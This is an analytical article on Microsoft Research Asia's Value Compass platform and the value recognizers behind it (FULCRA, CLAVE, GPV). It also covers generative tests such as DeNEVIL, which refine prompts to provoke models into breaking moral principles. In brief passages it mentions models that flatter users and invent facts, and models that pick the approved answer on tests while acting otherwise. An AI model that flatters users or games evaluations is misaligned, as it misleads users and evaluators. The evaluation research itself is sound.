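# Value Compass: Microsoft Research Asia's platform for evaluating the values of language models

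## What Value Compass is and which values it measures

Value Compass is a project at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, that studies the values of large language models. A large language model is a program that learns from text and answers prompts in ordinary language. The project's public platform scores 33 models on 27 value dimensions, including security, fairness and power. Each model answers test questions in free text, and the more its answers agree with a value, the higher it scores on that dimension.

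Xiaoyuan Yi leads the project, according to Yi's own page, *Value Compass*. Jing Yao is first author of several papers behind the platform, and Xing Xie, the laboratory's assistant managing director, is their last author. Work began in mid-2023. The group's researchers had until then studied toxicity, bias and misinformation in machine-written text, and they turned to values after ChatGPT upended their field, according to *My Research Reflections 2025*, by one of the group's members.

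Microsoft lists three research questions on the project's official page: what values AI has, what values it should adopt, and how to align it with human values that differ between cultures and change over time. Aligning a model means making it behave as people want. The second question includes whether models have a stable value structure at all and which values best reduce harm and satisfy users. The platform is mainly a tool for answering the first question.

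*Value Compass Leaderboard* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the platform under that name in January 2025, and Yi still used the name in a talk in April. By July, when Yao, Yi and colleagues presented *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna, "Leaderboard" had become "Benchmarks", but the basic design was the same. The platform's site shows the new title above an abstract that still refers to a leaderboard. The similarly named *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) is separate work that compared the survey answers of 112 people with those of five models.

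### What a basic value is

A basic value is a broad goal, such as security or benevolence, that motivates behaviour across many situations. The concept comes from social psychology, where researchers who use it hold that a short list of these goals covers most human motives, and that people everywhere recognise all of them but individuals and cultures rank them differently.

Basic values differ from preferences, moral rules and risks. Suppose a user asks a model how to read a partner's messages in secret. Labellers compare two draft answers, a refusal and a set of instructions, and pick the refusal. Their choice records a preference between two texts, but not the reason for it. "Do not read other people's letters" is a moral rule, which judges one type of act. A safety team would classify the request as a privacy violation, which is a risk, meaning a kind of harm that the model should not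 cause. In terms of basic values, the refusal supports self-direction, which includes independence and privacy, while the instructions support power, meaning control over other people. Both values are also relevant when someone asks how much say a school should give its pupils, a question that involves no obvious risk and that no moral rule settles.

A basic value need not be a virtue, either. Power and pleasure are both on the list.

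### Why the project settled on values

The group worked out its starting point in a literature survey, *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023). The survey sorts alignment research by whether it tries to align models with human instructions, human preferences or human values.

A model that meets the goal of instructions carries out the user's task. Developers train it on large collections of instructions paired with the desired outputs. Such a model can still answer curtly, invent facts or insult someone. Training on preferences reduces some of these problems. People write good answers or choose the better of several outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices in new cases. But nobody states why the better answers are better. Yao and colleagues see two weaknesses in this approach: general patterns are hard to learn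 from a limited number of specific choices, and labellers contradict one another, so the trained model may handle similar questions differently.

The survey defines human values as stated principles about what is good, what is bad and what ought to be done for humanity as a whole. Of the principles developers had already tried, the best known is "helpful, honest and harmless", which covers most situations but doesn't settle which part takes priority when they conflict. Another criticism in the survey is that a small number of researchers wrote many of the detailed rules under it. Datasets of social norms offer rules of thumb, but each fits one kind of situation, and no collection of them can cover everything. The survey favours value theories from social science, which researchers had tested on people for decades, partly because the other options fall short and partly because explicit values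 might give training a goal that generalises to new cases, stays stable in dilemmas and is open to inspection.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. People can read and dispute a written principle, which they cannot do with thousands of unexplained choices. But it does not follow that the principles should come from psychology. Constitutional AI, a training method the survey discusses, already had a model criticise and revise its answers against a written list of principles that was not based on psychological theory. A preference for psychology would need evidence that its values predict or govern what models do. In 2023 there was little such evidence. Yao and colleagues grant that nobody had investigated how these values relate to the risks of models, and that adapting the human theories to AI "still needs to be explored".

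The word "values" is also used in two senses. The survey defines values as what people ought to do, while the psychological theories describe what people actually pursue, including status and pleasure. A model that agreed with every basic value would therefore not necessarily be a good model, and someone still has to decide which values deserve weight.

### The argument against lists of risks

Three months later, the group (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) argued more specifically in *Value FULCRA* that lists of risks such as discrimination, insult and privacy violation fall short on clarity, adaptability and transparency, and that basic values provide all three. *Value FULCRA* also introduced a dataset of model answers with value labels.

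They define clarity as a precise goal that covers the full range of human values. They have a point about coverage, since a list of risks includes only what a model should avoid and leaves out everything else people care about. Their case on precision is weaker, because "Do not reveal a home address" is easier to check than "benevolence". GPT-4 did most of the labelling for the paper, and its labels for the ten basic values agreed at a rate of only about 0.72 when the wording of its prompt changed. Risk lists can also be imprecise. An undated report on the Value Compass site gives the example of adult content, which the platform's safety taxonomy counts as a harm even though it may be legitimate in sex education.

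Adaptability is the claim that a new culture or a more capable model requires new weights on the same values rather than a new list of values. If everyone recognises the same ten values, then American values are one set of weights on them and another country's values are a different set. Yi (2025) also argued in the April talk, *Value Compass Leaderboard*, that some risks get worse as models get larger and others appear without warning, so a list of risks compiled in advance will miss them. On this view, measuring values would reveal these risks because harmful behaviour follows from a model's priorities.

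The argument depends mostly on that last step, and the project has described the evidence for it in two ways. Yi spoke of "a clear correlation" between reported risks and a model's value priorities. The report on the project's site also describes correlations between values and behaviour, and between related dimensions of different value systems, but calls them "weak" and in need of further study. One of its examples is OpenAI's o3-mini, which does relatively poorly both on fairness and on avoiding toxic or biased content, but two low scores from one model are very little evidence of a correlation. Unless the link proves stronger, a profile of basic values can supplement a list of risks but not replace it.

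The project represents each answer as a value vector, a list of numbers with one entry per value. A developer can see which entries are off and how far the whole vector is from a target. This makes the measurement transparent, but not the model. Yi treats values as a "latent variable", a hidden quantity behind behaviour, and hopes that deciphering it would let researchers tell in advance whether a model will do something bad. But a label on an answer does not show what process produced it. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) is more careful on this point. It reports that models prompted with a description of certain values gave questionnaire answers in line with human data, but expressly draws no conclusion about the models' internal states.

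### Two theories about people

The platform combines four value systems, each a fixed set of dimensions for comparing models. The largest is psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory of basic values, which has three levels: four higher-order groups, ten basic values, and 58 concrete items that describe them. The platform scores models on the ten basic values.

| Higher-order group | Basic value | Meaning |
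|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge |
| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability, for society and for oneself |
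| | Conformity | Holding back impulses that would hurt others or break norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| | Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) summarises the structure as openness to change opposed to conservation, and self-transcendence opposed to self-enhancement. For example, someone who seeks novelty will find it hard to follow custom, and someone determined to get ahead will sometimes do so at a friend's expense.

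The platform makes little use of these conflicts, although they are the most distinctive part of the theory. It scores each value separately, so a model can score high on both power and universalism. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* instead uses Q methodology, in which respondents, here both people and models, must prioritize statements under the same constraints.

Five more dimensions come from moral foundations theory, which deals only with morality. It traces moral judgment to five foundations, each with an opposite: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. According to the theory, care evolved from the attachment of mammals to one another, fairness from the exchange of favours, loyalty from shifting tribal coalitions, authority from primate hierarchies, and sanctity from disgust at contamination.

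A language model has no such past, so it may have learned how people write about purity without having anything that corresponds to disgust. The platform's designers, Yao and colleagues, acknowledge that human values may not carry over smoothly to AI because of differences in cognition, and they add a third value system to compensate.

### A value system from models' own words

Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, tried to build a value system for models from scratch. They ran more than 30 models at different randomness settings, which gave them 525 "respondents". Each respondent completed sentences about the values behind its answers. The researchers used simple matching rules and GPT-4 to extract 43,884 words from the replies, which they reduced to 197 distinct value words. They then clustered these words using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items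 by how often they occur together. Finally, they regrouped the words by closeness of meaning and had a language model name the resulting groups.

Three dimensions came out, each with two subdimensions:

- Competence divides into self-competent (accuracy, knowledge) and user-oriented (helpful, informative).
- Character divides into social (friendliness) and idealistic (altruism, freedom).
- Integrity divides into professional (confidentiality, explainability) and ethical (justice, lack of bias).

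Pleasing the user and being accurate are both parts of competence, but they can conflict. According to Value Compass's report on its results, a model that leans towards user-oriented values may flatter users and invent facts. Biedma and colleagues therefore seem too quick to say that these dimensions, unlike Schwartz's, have no built-in conflicts.

The researchers repeated the procedure with models that had only learned to predict text and had received no later training in following instructions or behaving well. These models produced 564 distinct value words, almost three times as many as before, which fell into four dimensions that resemble Schwartz's two oppositions. One of them, LLaMA, listed family, happiness, work, money and faith among its values. Tulu 2, a model with instruction training, listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. So models seem to have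 the human pattern of values before the later training, which then obscures it with something like a professional code of conduct. The "unique" value system of models may largely reflect what developers asked for, and Biedma and colleagues themselves say that it reflects explicit human expectations.

The method has two weaknesses. The 525 respondents were thirty-odd models run under different settings, so they are not independent. The procedure also asks models to describe their own values, although the platform's designers reject questionnaires because self-description may not match conduct. This matters less for choosing dimensions than for scoring models on them, but the list may still omit values that models don't mention. Ten months later, *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated building a psychologically grounded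 value system for models as an open task and proposed another method.

Newer evidence on transfer comes from outside the project. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional Schwartz space as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. It then measured the distance between each model's distribution of answers and each country's. Most models were further from even the closest country than any two countries were from each other, a distance of at most 0.484. A shift in the average position accounted for nearly 92 per cent of the squared distance between models and countries. Of 21 representative models, 11 also showed less spread in their answers than the most uniform human group.

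Researchers can use Schwartz's ten values as coordinates to place a model and distinguish it from a human population. It is less clear whether the theory behind the coordinates also holds for models. Placing a model this way assumes, without testing, that the ten values divide up its answers sensibly. The word study by Biedma and colleagues comes closer to a test, but the human structure appeared only in models without later training, which are not the kind most people use. It seems safest to read a Schwartz score as a description of what a model writes, without inferring human motives or conflicts between them.

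### The safety taxonomy and the count of 27

The fourth system is, oddly enough, a list of risks. Yao and colleagues took it from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark of 2024, on the ground that well-known social risks remain a matter of wide concern. It has six domains, which divide into 16 tasks and 66 subcategories:

- representation and toxicity harms
- misinformation harms
- information and safety harms
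- malicious use
- human autonomy and integrity harms
- socioeconomic harms

The 27 dimensions are Schwartz's ten values, the five moral foundations, the six subdimensions of the models' own system (its three main dimensions are not counted separately) and these six domains. More than a fifth of the dimensions are thus the kind of risk categories that the project set out to get beyond. Including them is a sensible hedge because the known links between values and risks are so weak, but the phrase "27 value dimensions" overstates how many values the platform measures.

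The list does not appear to have grown. In December 2026, the results report on the project's site covered the same four systems, and its newest models, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, dated from early 2025. The group's more recent work focused on collecting hard cases. Microsoft Research Asia's *Global AI Value Challenge* (2026), open from May to August, invited researchers to submit realistic ethical dilemmas with proposed answers and justifications. A panel of experts then judged only the dilemmas that current models failed to answer correctly, for use in a new dataset.

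## Recognising a value in a model's answer

Value Compass scores models on values such as security and benevolence using a program called a value recognizer. The recognizer takes a prompt and a model's free-text answer and gives each value one of three labels: +1 if the answer supports the value, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 if it is unrelated to it. These labels form the answer's value vector. The recognizer uses the prompt only as context, so a shocking question doesn't lower the score of a model that handles it well. Because free text has no answer key, every score on the platform depends on the recognizer's accuracy.

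*Value FULCRA*, by Yao and colleagues, gives the example of two models' answers to a user who asks what it costs to hire a contract killer. One model warns that this is illegal and suggests help for anyone in danger. Its answer is labelled +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. The other model gives price information, and its answer is labelled −1 for conformity and security but +1 for achievement.

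That last label is odd because achievement in Schwartz's sense means personal success, and a price list for murder doesn't clearly serve anyone's success. The labellers seem to have counted completing the task as achievement. The same pattern appeared throughout the dataset, where answers supported achievement even more often than they supported the socially minded values. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to complete tasks. A high achievement score may therefore reflect little more than compliance.

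In another example from the instructions to the labellers, a parent asks how to put a tracker on a daughter's phone and the model explains how. The sample labels count this answer as both strong support for family security and opposition to independence, freedom of action and privacy. The freedom labelled here is the daughter's. The parent's freedom to act gets no label, and the instructions contain no rule about whose interests count.

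### FULCRA: labels from GPT-4, corrected by people

The FULCRA preprint of November 2023 starts from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions that tend to provoke unsafe answers. Yao and colleagues took 2,500 of the questions and two answers to each, for a total of 5,000 answers. They labelled the answers on Schwartz's concrete items, such as "have privacy" or "be daring", and then converted these into labels for the ten values. The prompts list only 54 of the 58 items, because they dropped some that were not clearly tied to one value.

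GPT-4 labelled every answer five times, each time with a different prompt. One prompt asked for all relevant items at once, another split the list in two, and a third went through the items one by one. A fourth told GPT-4 to act as an expert in psychology and sociology, and the last changed the order of the items. The most frequent of the five labels became the final one. When the five disagreed too much, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology made the final decision. The exact cut-off is unclear. The printed formula adds up the differences between the five labellings and the most frequent one, so a higher score means more disagreement, but according to the text, the annotators decided the answers that scored below 0.6.

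To check the labels, the group had GPT-4 and the three annotators label 200 answers from scratch. GPT-4's labels agreed across prompts about as often as the annotators agreed with one another, or more often, and Yao and colleagues conclude that it is as reliable as people on this task. But GPT-4 can make the same mistake under all five prompts, so this agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right. The annotators also agreed with one another much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they labelled from scratch. Yao and colleagues count this in the labels' favour, but agreement would also rise if the annotators tended to leave plausible labels unchanged.

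The group then trained five smaller models to reproduce the labels, keeping a tenth of the data for testing. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, did best, with an overall accuracy of 83.2 per cent. Accuracy varied a lot between values.

| Basic value | Llama-2-7B (%) | Range across the five models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 96.3 | 94.2–96.3 |
| Stimulation | 94.4 | 93.5–95.2 |
| Hedonism | 93.5 | 93.5–94.4 |
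| Power | 90.7 | 87.2–90.7 |
| Universalism | 89.8 | 82.8–89.8 |
| Achievement | 78.9 | 68.0–78.9 |
| Conformity | 76.7 | 65.2–76.7 |
| Self-direction | 76.5 | 60.7–76.5 |
| Security | 71.6 | 58.3–71.6 |
| Benevolence | 63.0 | 54.9–68.6 |

Few answers to dangerous questions have anything to do with hedonism or stimulation, so a program that always output 0 would be right most of the time on these values. The preprint gives no such baseline. If spotting hedonism in this test took skill, the better models would probably score clearly higher than the rest, but the right-hand column shows all five within one point of each other. On benevolence they are almost 14 points apart. The overall figure is roughly the average of the scores for the ten values, so the easy values raise it. The five values below 80 per cent average only about 73.

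Unfortunately, some of the values that are hard to identify are important for safety. In a sample of 500 labelled answers, safe answers mostly supported security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and unsafe ones usually opposed them. The recognizer still gave sensible results when the group ran it on new answers from five models. Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-13B scored lower on those four values than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A reward model and a safety check by ChatGPT also ranked the two GPT models first and Vicuna last. These results are encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because the questions were chosen for their danger and a recognizer can do well on such questions largely by distinguishing refusal from compliance.

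The version published at the NAACL conference in 2024 has 20,000 pairs of answers and value vectors, and it adds BaseAlign, a method for training a model towards chosen values. The preprint had only outlined the idea. Developers would first set a target vector, which could come from experts such as sociologists, a survey of a country's population or a questionnaire filled in by a single user. They would then train the model to give answers whose vectors are closer to the target. The recognizer's errors would matter more in training than in a test, because they would also affect what the model learns. On benevolence, the preprint's best overall recognizer was wrong more than a third of the time.

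### CLAVE: one model reads, another judges

Value Compass uses a later recognizer than FULCRA's. *CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) describes this recognizer, which combines two models with opposite weaknesses. A large commercial model such as GPT-4 can handle almost any phrasing, but it applies its own interpretation of a value and is hard to steer towards a different definition. In one case from the paper, GPT-4 correctly judged a reply to a user planning violence when asked about safety risks, but misjudged the same reply when asked about Schwartz's value of security. A small model can learn a definition from labelled examples, but it tends to rely on their wording, so a light paraphrase may change its judgement.

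CLAVE therefore uses the large model to describe what an answer does and the small model to judge it. The description consists of "value concepts", which are short, general statements. For example, instructions for breaking into a house and instructions for holding someone captive share few words, but both fall under the concept "providing steps to commit illegal activities".

To build the stock of concepts for each value, GPT-4 first reads human-labelled answers in small batches of similar cases and writes down the features that explain the labels. The program then groups features that mean nearly the same thing and keeps the most typical one from each group. When a new answer comes in, GPT-4 extracts its concepts from scratch. The program replaces each concept with the closest ones in stock if they are similar enough (the threshold was 0.7), and otherwise keeps the new concept. The small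 model then gets the answer, the definition of the value and the concepts, and the program chooses the label to which the model gives the highest probability.

According to the abstract, CLAVE can adapt to any value system with fewer than 100 labelled examples per value, but the main experiments used up to 100 for each label, and so up to 300 for one of Schwartz's values. The claim still has some support, because CLAVE's lead over a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the risk and Schwartz data was largest with only 10 or 20 examples.

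Yao and colleagues built ValEval for testing, with more than 13,000 labelled texts on 14 social risks, Schwartz's ten values and the five moral foundations. Three people with a background in psychology or a related field labelled each text, and the majority decided the label. They agreed about 85 per cent of the time on Schwartz's values and 73 per cent on moral foundations. The test set includes ordinary texts, reworded texts and texts about new scenarios from other datasets. The reworded texts either keep the original label or reverse it through a small edit. The table gives the accuracy in per cent on ordinary, reworded and new texts, in that order.

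| Recognizer | Social risks | Schwartz values | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, plain prompt | 85 / 81 / 90 | 54 / 68 / 72 | 39 / 54 / 25 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 89 / 77 / 54 | 76 / 71 / 76 | 68 / 47 / 29 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 88 / 78 / 74 | 78 / 71 / 83 | 68 / 51 / 32 |
| FULCRA's recognizer | – | 72 / 62 / 78 | – |
| CLAVE with Mistral-7B | 88 / 84 / 89 | 75 / 75 / 82 | 68 / 51 / 35 |
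| Crowd workers | 86 / 86 / 89 | 60 / 69 / 89 | 86 / 83 / 49 |

CLAVE does no better than the small model inside it on ordinary texts. It helps with unfamiliar material, above all on social risks, where the small model alone falls to 54 per cent in new scenarios and CLAVE stays at 89. The gain is smaller for Schwartz's values. On moral foundations in new scenarios, CLAVE scores 35 per cent, which is poor for a choice among three labels, while Kaleido, an older recognizer, reached 65. Yao and colleagues' statement that CLAVE is best or comparable everywhere is therefore too generous. The test itself may partly explain the low score, since even the crowd workers reached only 49 per cent. The group had taken these scenarios from a set of short moral stories and assigned each story's norm to a foundation, which is often a matter of opinion.

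FULCRA's own recognizer scored 72 per cent here, down from 83 per cent in its preprint. The drop is consistent with the suspicion that easy zeros inflated the earlier figure, although the new human labels could explain some of it.

Crowd workers chose the "correct" label for Schwartz's values only 60 per cent of the time, although they had the same guidelines as the trained annotators. Those labels evidently reflect a specialist's reading of the theory, and CLAVE comes closer to it than ordinary people do because its small model was trained on labels of that kind. Users may not recognise their own idea of security or tradition in the scores.

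CLAVE was also clearly less accurate when it had to use a new concept than when it found a match among its stored ones. This is awkward for the project, because a main argument for basic values was that they would cover behaviour nobody had thought to list.

### GPV: breaking a text into statements

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents a third method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV). The researchers are all at Peking University, not Microsoft, and Microsoft's list of the project's representative publications includes FULCRA and CLAVE but not GPV. GPV breaks an answer into parts before judging it, while FULCRA and CLAVE judge the answer as a whole.

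The program cuts a text into pieces of about 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and GPT-3.5 turns each piece into "perceptions", short statements that make sense on their own and reveal something the author cares about, such as a belief in equal rights. A second model, ValueLlama, then scores each statement. Ye and colleagues made ValueLlama by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on items from 44 psychological inventories and on a set of machine-written values with machine labels that people had checked.

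ValueLlama first estimates whether a statement is relevant to a value. If the probability is above one half, it estimates how likely the statement is to support the value, to oppose it, or to need more context. The score is

w = p(support) − p(oppose),

so a statement with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 gets 0.85. If the statement is irrelevant or needs more context, it gets no score at all. The author's score on a value is the average over the statements that remain. This avoids FULCRA's problem with zeros, since a value that a text doesn't touch stays unmeasured. The price is that an average can rest on very few statements.

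In a test on 200 inventory items for values left out of training, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly in 90 per cent of cases and direction in 91.5 per cent, beating GPT-4 Turbo on both. These items are much tidier than a chatbot's prose, and 146 of the 200 supported their value, so a program that always chose "support" would have got the direction right 73 per cent of the time. Four trained students checked the splitting step on 88 statements from blogs and found that roughly nine in ten met each criterion.

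Ye and colleagues applied GPV to 791 blogs. Nearly 87 per cent of the individual scores pointed the same way as the blogger's average, a measure they call stability. Much of this agreement is automatic, because the average is calculated from those same scores. A better test is to compare GPV with an established dictionary method that counts value-related words. The two methods' scores for each of the four higher-order groups correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09, and for power and hedonism the correlation was practically zero. Ye and colleagues say the correlations are "not strong" but in the expected direction. They also show why the dictionary might be at fault. It misses a pupil's pride in a teacher's praise, and it counts picking up money as a sign that the writer values power. Still, the two methods agree too little for the comparison to validate either one.

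The results look better for models. GPT-4o wrote five open questions for each value, many of them dilemmas, and 17 models answered them. As Schwartz's theory predicts, the models' GPV scores for neighbouring values on his circle tended to rise together, while those for opposing values tended to diverge. With questionnaires, almost all correlations between values were positive, probably because some models agree with any statement they are given. For four pairs of related values from different theories, the average correlation was 0.57 with GPV and 0.21 with questionnaires.

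The circular structure of human values in these results may come from the recognizer, ValueLlama, so the results don't establish that the models have that structure. Biedma and colleagues had found it only in models without later training. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama had learned how values relate to one another and uses that knowledge to produce "more coherent" measurements. If it has learned that people who like novelty also like independence, it may detect both in the same sentence.

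The researchers also tested whether values predict safety. GPV scored the models' answers to 100 prompts from the data behind SALAD-Bench, and a simple linear classifier then predicted which of two models had the higher safety score on that benchmark. It was right 86 per cent of the time with GPV, compared with 68 and 57 per cent with two questionnaire methods and 50 per cent for guessing. Schwartz's values, which are central to Value Compass, reached only 73 per cent. The best result came from six cultural dimensions by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Among these, long-term orientation predicted higher safety, while individualism and power distance predicted lower safety.

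I would not build much on the 86 per cent.

Each test round compared only four models, or six pairs, and the accuracy varied by 14 points either way over 30 random splits. The reported accuracy is also that of the best of 15 combinations of value systems. GPV analysed answers to safety prompts from the same source as the safety scores, while the questionnaires had no such material, so GPV may have detected refusals as much as values.

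### What the recognizers inherit from their judges

All three methods lean on a language model to say what a text means. They differ in where people can correct it.

| Method | What it labels | Human data | What the judging model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULCRA | A whole answer, on items that add up to ten values | Corrections to GPT-4's least consistent labels | Most of the labels |
| CLAVE | A whole answer, one value at a time | Up to 100 examples per label of each value | Which features of the answer count |
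| GPV | Short statements taken from a text | Existing inventories and checked machine labels; nothing new for a new value system | Which statements to score, and how |

Human judgement has the most influence in CLAVE, since its small model learns directly from people's labels. But if GPT-4 misses a feature of the answer, the concepts will lack it. FULCRA sends people only the cases on which GPT-4 is inconsistent, so they don't see the errors it makes consistently. GPV takes the least work to adapt to a new set of values, but it then has the fewest safeguards.

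Later work on model judges gives examples of such errors. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared the ratings of several models with human ratings. On empathy, GPT-4o's average rating was 4.77, while the human average was 3.96. Its ratings rose and fell with the human ratings (0.84 on a measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect), but agreement on the scores themselves was only 0.29. On safety, even consistency was weak, at 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

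If a value recognizer is lenient in the same way, it will turn some zeros into +1. This does little harm when comparing two models on the same value, because both scores rise. It does more harm when comparing one model's benevolence with its power, since the recognizer may score benevolence more leniently than power. Nobody has measured CLAVE's leniency for each value separately. Its human examples should reduce the leniency, at least for answers that resemble them.

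Three labels are also too coarse to show how strongly an answer supports or opposes a value. FULCRA's prompts for GPT-4 distinguished several degrees of support, from a minor role to supreme importance, but the dataset keeps only +1 for support. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses a prompt with five labels, from strong opposition to strong support. The prompt tells the judge to look at intent, actions and attitudes, and not to treat phrases like "I value" as sufficient evidence. This is useful because a model can easily learn to name a value while giving advice that goes against it.

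A finer scale would still not reveal a model's motives, although FULCRA's prompts ask which values "guide" an answer. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tests how models handle professional norms, uses the more careful term "stated justification" for the reasons a model gives.

Language is a further source of bias. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that ValEval is mainly in English and may favour the concerns of English-speaking regions, and Ye and colleagues tested models only in English. Neither group has shown that its recognizer identifies values in Chinese or Arabic answers as well as in English ones, or that annotators from another culture would have given the same labels.

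## Value conformity and tests that change with the models

A value recognizer can only label the answers it receives, so a model's score also depends on the questions. Value Compass asks open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, and its designers replace the questions as models change. Both decisions have good reasons behind them, but they can lower scores or widen the gaps between models even if the models' values stay the same.

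### Knowing the approved answer and acting on it

Discriminative evaluation tests a model's values with multiple-choice questions, moral judgments and questionnaires. Generative evaluation gives the model realistic prompts and infers its values from its free-text answers. The two methods can give different results. A chatbot asked whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages in secret will almost certainly pick "yes", but it may explain the steps if a worried spouse asks how to do it.

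Yao and colleagues argue that discriminative tests mainly measure a model's knowledge of values. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023), who introduced the group's first generative test in *DENEVIL*, also distrust discriminative tests because a model may choose the answer it has learned people like, and a weak model may not understand the question.

The platform's score, value conformity, is the average of the recognizer's labels:

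S = (1 / NK) Σᵢ Σₖ F(qᵢ, rᵢₖ)

N is the number of test items, K is the number of answers sampled for each item, and F is the label (+1, 0 or −1) for answer k to item i. The January 2025 version of the formula used only one answer per item. Sampling several makes the score steadier, because a model may answer the same question differently each time.

Very different patterns of answers can produce the same score. A model that supports security in 50 of 100 answers and never opposes it gets 0.5. So does a model that supports it in 75 and opposes it in 25, though a user would probably want to know about those 25. The formula also doesn't account for how hard the questions are.

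### Better measurement or harder questions?

Yao and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo with moral judgments, questionnaires and generative prompts. Both models scored lower on the generative prompts, which the group takes as a sign of the gap between knowing and doing.

Duan and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023 with four models. The models generally scored highest on moral judgments and lowest on generative prompts. On questionnaires, models that had been further trained to behave well scored fairly high, and the base Llama-2-70B scored much lower. But the three scores are in different units. The moral judgment score is the accuracy of a model's judgments, the questionnaire score is its agreement with the statements, and the generative score is 100 minus a measure of how often its answers violate a principle.

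Duan and colleagues also built the generative prompts to be difficult. ChatGPT first wrote short stories in which someone breaks a moral principle, then cut each story before the violation, and the opening became the prompt. The group's refinement method, DeNEVIL, then has a model write several continuations that break the principle but still fit the opening, and searches for a new opening that makes those continuations more likely. After three rounds, they had 2,397 prompts covering 522 principles, sorted under the five moral foundations.

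Duan and colleagues had 27 models continue each prompt ten times and used a classifier to judge the continuations. ChatGPT did best, but its violation score was about 70 out of 100 on the 1,965 prompts used in a later experiment. They conclude that most models are "essentially misaligned".

That conclusion goes too far. When Duan and colleagues varied the number of refinement rounds, ChatGPT's violations rose with each round and levelled off at around five. The model was the same throughout, so part of its low score comes from the refinement. It is also doubtful that the test measures conduct, because a model that continues a story in which a character cheats has not cheated anyone. The researchers themselves suggest that GPT-4 may have done worse than ChatGPT because it wrote more elaborate stories.

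A harder multiple-choice test would also lower scores, so a lower score does not show that generative evaluation is the better measure. Better evidence would be that generative scores predict how models behave on prompts that nobody selected for difficulty. The GPV experiment on safety scores was a small attempt at this. The more basic argument for generative evaluation, which doesn't depend on comparing scores, is that people mostly use chatbots for free text, so it makes sense to test free text.

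Researchers still use both methods. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) collected 40 questionnaire answers and 1,440 answers to value conflicts from each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scores from its judge, GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.87 with the models' own questionnaire ratings. This correlation is a check on the judge and doesn't establish that a model's questionnaire answers predict what it does when values conflict.

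### Value Portrait: self-rating with tested items

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) keep self-rating but change how they choose the items. They took 104 real questions from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum and a newspaper advice column, and GPT-4o wrote five answers to each, making 520 items. A group of 681 people rated how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each item. They also filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. An item counts towards a value only if the correlation between people's ratings of the item and their scores on that value is at least 0.3. Models then rate the same items on the same six-point scale.

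This ties each item to people who hold the value, rather than to a labeller's reading of the text. When Han and colleagues tested a sample from FULCRA this way, only 10 per cent of the items matched their original labels. They attributed the mismatches to the biases and stereotypes of the labellers, human or machine.

The figure is worrying for FULCRA, but it doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the labels are wrong. An answer can express benevolence even if benevolent people don't agree with it more than others do. If nearly everyone agrees with a kind answer, for example, their ratings vary too little to correlate with anything.

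A fair number of Value Portrait's items may appear related to a value only by chance. Its 520 items and ten values form 5,200 possible pairs, of which 549 had a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction. With 46 raters per item, roughly 220 pairs would pass that threshold by chance even if no answer were related to any value. The evidence for the items' validity is the same set of correlations used to select them.

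When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But the benevolence items may not measure benevolence well in models, or the score may have had little room to rise, since benevolence was already among the values that most of the 44 tested models rated highest. Also, a model that agrees with an answer might not give that answer in its own writing, which was the original objection to self-rating.

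### How the platform renews its questions

Any fixed test gets less useful with time. Data contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, inflates scores. Once nearly all models score close to the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish them, which is known as a ceiling effect. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that successive GPT versions looked less and less toxic on an old set of prompts but still produced much more harmful text on newer sets.

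In the January 2025 design, the platform keeps questions that separate the current models. It measures how well a question separates them by the entropy of the labels given to their answers. The entropy is zero when all the labels are the same and grows as they become more evenly mixed. If two of four models support a value and two oppose it, the entropy is 1 bit.

The program refines low-entropy questions with a version of DeNEVIL's method. A randomly chosen model answers the question again, this time instructed to take the opposite position on the value, and then infers a question that would lead to such an answer. The program measures the new question's entropy across all models. Finally, it trains a generator on these results to write questions with whatever separating power the designers ask for.

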